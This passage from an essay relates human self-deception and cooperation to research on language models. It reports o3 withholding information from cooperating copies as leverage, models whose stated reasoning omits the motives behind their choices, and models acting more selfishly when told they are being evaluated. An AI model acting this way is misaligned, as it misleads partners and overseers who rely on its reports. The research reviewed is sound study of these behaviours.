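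They contrast the worried ignorance in their model with the untroubled ignorance that Trivers had in mind. Worried ignorance can make someone a better partner. Suppose Rose already has Bill's cap and could gain 1 by keeping her own. She thinks there is an even chance that she is a loyal person, and being sure that she is loyal would be worth 4 more to her than being sure that she is not. If only a disloyal person would keep the cap, keeping it would cut her estimate of that chance from 50% to 0. She would lose 2 and gain only 1, so she hands the cap over even if nobody else will ever know. If she were already certain what she was like, she would lose this reason to be honest. But she can also protect her self-image with an excuse for keeping the cap, such as telling herself that Bill never wanted it.

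### When someone punishes what you think

A person may also hide a motive from herself because someone would punish her for having it. In *The Hostile Telepaths Problem* (2024), the LessWrong writer Valentine uses "hostile telepath" to mean someone who can partly read your feelings and intentions and may hurt you for what they find. Suppose a boy hits his sister, and his father tells him to say sorry and mean it. The boy isn't sorry, and his father can usually tell. If the boy can't change how he feels or hide it from his father, he can protect himself by becoming unaware of how he feels, so that he sincerely believes he is sorry.

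This resembles Trivers's hypothesis, but the boy isn't trying to exploit anyone, and he has to live with the result. Valentine thinks this kind of self-deception can later look like a personal flaw, or show up as distraction, mental fog or failure to follow through on decisions.

The alternative is to become harder for the other person to read while staying honest with yourself. You can keep some things private, stay silent when it suits you or mislead the other person. Valentine calls such defences *occlumency*, the Harry Potter books' term for shielding one's mind from intruders. Once the boy can safely keep a thought to himself, he no longer needs to hide it from himself. The father could also solve the problem by accepting an apology without checking the feeling behind it.

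Privacy from others can therefore make self-knowledge safer, and this affects what Bill should punish. If he ends the friendship whenever Rose admits that she is tempted to let him down, she has a reason to stop noticing her temptations. She then can't warn him about them or ask him to hold her car keys. If he objects only when she lets him down, she can admit her temptations to herself and to him without losing the friendship.

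### Telling a loyal partner from a self-deceived cheat

People who don't know their own motives may be reliable because they can't tamper with them, but the same ignorance can hide an intention to exploit. Their partners may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because in both the person promises sincerely and can't say what will drive her when the time comes.

Such cheats could undermine cooperation among Gauthier's constrained maximisers. If half the population is constrained and cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time, constraint is the better strategy in the caps game only if cheats pass for cooperators less than 40% of the time. If cheats who know they plan to cheat pass 20% of the time, and self-deceived cheats pass as often as real cooperators, constraint becomes the worse strategy once more than a third of cheats deceive themselves. Self-deceived cheats actually have the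 feeling that the imitators in Frank's model have to learn to fake.

But someone who sincerely believes that she will return Bill's help may end up returning it, because many people keep promises even when they could safely break them. To gain from her self-deception, she needs an excuse, when the time comes, that lets her keep her cap and still think well of herself. Bill should therefore look at when she makes excuses. Suppose a loyal partner keeps 95% of her promises, while a self-deceived cheat keeps 95% when she has little to gain by breaking them but only 30% when she has a lot to gain. Bill can then learn which kind she is only from the promises she has a lot to gain by breaking. If he starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, seeing her keep three of these raises the probability that she is loyal to 97%.

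Bill can also check whether Rose's mistakes tend to favour her. Someone who just lacks insight will sometimes make mistakes that leave her worse off. If Rose adds up the bills after a holiday and makes eight mistakes, each equally likely to go either way, the probability that all eight favour her is 1 in 256. Bill can't tell from such a result whether she is lying to him or to herself, but he should check the bills in either case.

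Her manner is a less reliable guide. McKay and colleagues suggest that people who haven't quite convinced themselves may insist too much, and the example of the doctoral student's sherry suggests that they react badly to doubt. But an honest person may also be furious at an unfair accusation. The body may sometimes reveal what a person doesn't admit to herself. In an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice often showed a skin response suggesting they had detected it. Critics reply that a skin response isn't a belief. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* describes "partial lies" by people who had received uncertain feedback on their performance. Their skin responses and behaviour still showed signs of deception, but they may have been deceiving themselves or half aware that they were lying.

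Von Hippel advises thinking about what might be motivating anyone who tries to convince you of something, since he may be deceiving himself as well as you. Bill can go further and change Rose's motives. Suppose he asks her to leave 2 with a friend and lose it if she doesn't hand over her cap. A loyal partner loses nothing by agreeing. A self-deceived cheat may also agree, because she believes she will keep her word. Breaking it would then gain her 1 but lose her 2. Or her deep belief may lead her to find some reason to refuse, in which case Bill keeps his cap. He doesn't need to know which kind of partner she is, but the friend must be able to see whether she handed over her cap.

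## What language models show about reasoning, cooperation and self-knowledge

Gur and Sackeim had to measure skin responses to find out what people might be hiding from themselves. Researchers can examine a language model far more closely if they have its weights (its numerical parameters), because they can copy it, run the copies under different conditions and record the internal activity behind each answer. The model can't examine itself this way. It can write out its reasoning, but the experiments with planted hints showed that this reasoning often leaves out what produced the answer.

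Outsiders may therefore be able to detect more about a model's internal state than the model can report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using OLMo 3 32B, an open model from 2025. They gave the model nine short numbered sentences and disturbed its internal activity while it processed one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

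### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and several researchers have asked whether this makes them worse partners. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a Public Goods game. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens, and the researchers multiplied the tokens contributed to the pot by 1.6. When all seven shared one pot, a copy got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so it did best by contributing nothing. In each round, the copies could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

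The table counts a decision as free-riding if the copy paid in five tokens or fewer.

| Model and year of release | Reasoning model | Average payment | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (2025) | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
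| o3-mini, low effort (2025) | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (2024) | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (2024) | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models clearly contributed less, but this is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause. They differ from the other models in more than their reasoning, and the researchers asked every model to justify its decisions, so even the non-reasoning models wrote out some justification. In the only comparison within a single model, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. That evidence is also weak, because the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort.

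Free-riding pays in that game, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models without that incentive. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, many of which other copies held. A copy lost nothing by sending a piece, and every copy had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for information, shared it and submitted its work promptly completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. All four models date from 2025.

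The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When a program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, o3 reached 15%. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's original output.

Every round, each copy also wrote thoughts that the other copies couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in 0.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

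This doesn't show that reasoning reduces cooperation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, is also a reasoning model. The thoughts weren't a reliable guide to behaviour either. With automated requests, o3-mini reached only 17% of the maximum, about as little as o3, but just 0.1% of its thoughts contained the telltale phrases. Reading the models' thoughts would therefore have warned someone about o3 but not o3-mini.

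### When models remember more of the past

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. Two or three copies of a model played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a Public Goods game or a trust game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The study compared the same models with and without written reasoning, and varied how many previous rounds the copies could see, from none to 80.

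Copies that saw no past rounds usually defected. Cooperation tended to peak when they saw a few rounds, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game it fell as they saw more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B (2025) cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, which Liu and colleagues classed as immune, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

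Cooperation fell because of what the copies remembered, not because of how much text they had to read. When the researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. In pairs where one copy saw two rounds and the other saw 80, the copy with the longer memory was less cooperative. It could still see defections that its partner no longer saw and so could not hold against it.

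Longer memories generally did less harm when the models had to answer without reasoning first. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B (2024) could see 80 past rounds and cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning but 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues singled out this game as the one where reasoning hurt that model most, so the effect isn't typical.

Reasoning can also sustain cooperation. The researchers further trained Mistral-7B (2023) on examples of reasoning about future rounds in the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which the examples didn't cover. Since 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning itself undermines cooperation.

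### Newer reasoning models

A more recent experiment found no general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. The older models, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o (both 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (turn of 2025), cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time. The newer reasoning models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 (both late 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026), cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time.

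The newer models were more selective, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They were also better at working out the best move. In a game where cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' defections may therefore have been mistakes.

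The newer models differ more sharply in the last round. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. In Gauthier's terms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like a constrained maximiser and GPT-5.2 like a straightforward one. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't determine which kind of maximiser a model resembles.

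de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training. To isolate the effect of reasoning, someone would have to switch it on and off, or vary its length, in a single up-to-date model.

### Why these experiments don't test self-opacity

These studies all examine how models deliberate, what they remember or how they differ from one another, but none varies what a model knows about its own motives. When asked about its dispositions, a model that answers at once may describe them as well as one that reasons first. A copy that can't see old defections resembles Rose with her envelope closed, because it lacks a fact about the situation. The record includes the copy's own past moves, so the copy might infer something about itself from them, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

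For a proper test, researchers would train a model to keep agreements, make two copies, and train only one copy to describe this disposition accurately. They would then give both copies the same chances to profit by breaking agreements. If self-opacity makes commitments more reliable, the copy that can describe its disposition should break more agreements.

One reason to doubt that it would is that a model can't alter its weights in an ordinary conversation, however well it understands them. It can still reason its way to an exception, though, as a person can.

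### What models can report about themselves

Researchers can already give a model a motive and ask it to describe the result. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. For Macbeth, for instance, the models chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers assigned random weights to the features and trained the models on the resulting choices, without showing the models the weights.

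In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how much each feature mattered. The correlation between these answers and the weights that guided the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models without the training scored close to zero, so common sense about flats didn't explain the result. The people who chose between rental homes in the study by Morris and colleagues were more accurate.

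Reports about a thought as it happens are less reliable. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (29 October 2025) presents experiments that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes in full. The researchers recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity as it processed a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to its activity in an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected the injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

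Another of these experiments is relevant to promises because it concerns what a model thinks it intended. The researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's answer, and the model called it an accident. When they also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it called the word intentional. The model seems to have relied on that earlier activity and not only on the text. But someone who can alter it can give the model a false belief about what it meant.

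In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that experiments like these don't establish self-monitoring, because a model may detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its own activity. They added trials that used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly changing its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Anthropic's original models, because outsiders can't alter those models' internal activity.

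They also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models predicted categories that the experimenters had derived from the models' internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well or better, so making the predictions didn't require access to this activity.

Even a genuine report about internal activity may draw on something very simple. Rubin and colleagues found that their classifier could locate the disturbed sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11% by chance. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model that learns to report it may still be unable to report anything about its motives.

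### Inability or inattention

If people report their thoughts more accurately when prompted to watch them, they were probably inattentive before. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies a similar test to two 2025 models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. The models reported injected concepts more accurately when told that injections might occur than when asked only whether they noticed anything unusual. This looks like inattention, though the first prompt also specified what to look for. Further hints about what an injection might be like made the reports worse, and no wording made them reliable.

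Altering the model had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 27B initially detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. Its developer had trained it to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspected this training had also taught it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern behind refusals, it detected 63.8% of injections and raised false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. In another test, they trained a single fixed set of numbers and added it to the model's activity, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

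So the model often had the information but didn't report it, like an employee who has noticed a problem but has learned to answer "no" whenever anyone asks. This doesn't match any of the doctor's four situations.

Training models to report accurately also helps. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on correct descriptions of half the characters' weights, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 when they tested the models on the other half. The models also became better at describing preferences they had before the experiment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that small open models can learn to locate disturbances. But Singh and colleagues caution that such training may build a new mechanism for a particular task instead of revealing a general ability. Better reports after training show that a model can learn to use the information, but not whether it could already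 do so.

The early version of OLMo 3 32B that Rubin and colleagues tested is a clearer case of inability. A classifier could detect the trace, but the model's answers did not reflect it. Even the finished base model's access was uneven. It located 89.6% of disturbances that the researchers introduced in its first layer, but only 37.7% of equally strong ones introduced six layers later.

### Stated reasons and revealed preferences

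*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, October 2026) compared models' stated reasons with their choices. It tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In a simulated world, each model had to earn credits to pay for its own computing, and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that gave different tasks and credits to itself and another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

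GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to shut down so that its "continuation" could earn 10,000 extra credits, but almost never so that its "fork" could, even though only that word in the description changed. With most partners, it gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks when future partners would know about it. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any partner's credits as highly as its own, and whether future partners would know made little difference. But it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare credits on video games.

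Perrault and Wilder then measured how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive. If publicity raised the share of generous choices from 40% to 60%, for example, and responses that mentioned reputation accounted for only 5 of those 20 percentage points, someone who relied on the stated reasons would miss three quarters of the effect.

Most of GLM 5.3's changes came from responses that mentioned the motive. One exception was that it treated the video-game player differently when allocating preferred tasks, without clearly citing the motive in its reasoning. Several of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes barely showed up in its text. Claude Fable 5.1's text was more informative, though some changes didn't show up there either.

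The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the researchers could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning but only summaries of the other two models' reasoning, and the summaries may have left out motives. The results may also not carry over to real work. The world was plainly artificial, and GLM 5.3 remarked on this in 19% of responses even in the basic version. When the instructions presented the game as a repeated evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much more selfish.

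### What a partner could rely on

Suppose Rose sends an AI agent to trade caps with Bill, who has to decide whether to hand his over first. He could ask the agent what it will do, look at what it has done before or have someone examine its weights.

The agent's account of itself is the weakest of these. GPT-4o's reports explained only about 29% of the variation in the weights behind its choices before extra training, and about 55% afterwards. Nobody has shown that models can describe their tendency to keep agreements even that well. The agent's account can still suggest what to check. For example, if the agent mentions its reputation, Bill can find out how it behaves when nobody will hear about what it did.

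A track record is more useful, and a model's can be much longer than a person's, because every copy with the same weights adds to it. But Bill has to look at how the agent behaved in similar conditions. He gains from handing over his cap if the chance of getting one back is above one in three. He could expect 1.76 if the agent cooperated as often as GPT-OSS-20B did with a two-round memory, but −0.38 if it cooperated as rarely as that model did with an 80-round memory. A good record in long relationships can also mislead him about a single exchange, because the only round is also the last. An agent that behaved as GPT-5.2 did with generous partners would help in the first 19 rounds of a 20-round game and defect in the last, leaving Bill with 37 instead of 40.

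Inspection can reveal things that the agent can't report, but it can't replace a track record. Rubin and colleagues could train their classifier because they knew which sentence they had disturbed. Bill would need many examples of agreements that the agent had kept or broken to train one that recognises whether it will keep its word. The researchers' classifiers were also sensitive to changes in the wording and numbering of the text, so one that worked in the laboratory might fail in a real negotiation. If the weights are secret, only the developer can inspect the agent.

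Whichever evidence Bill uses, he has to know that it comes from the same agent he will be dealing with. A new version, a different instruction or a longer memory could make the old evidence useless. He should ask Rose or the developer to promise not to change these before the trade, and to put up something they would lose if they did.
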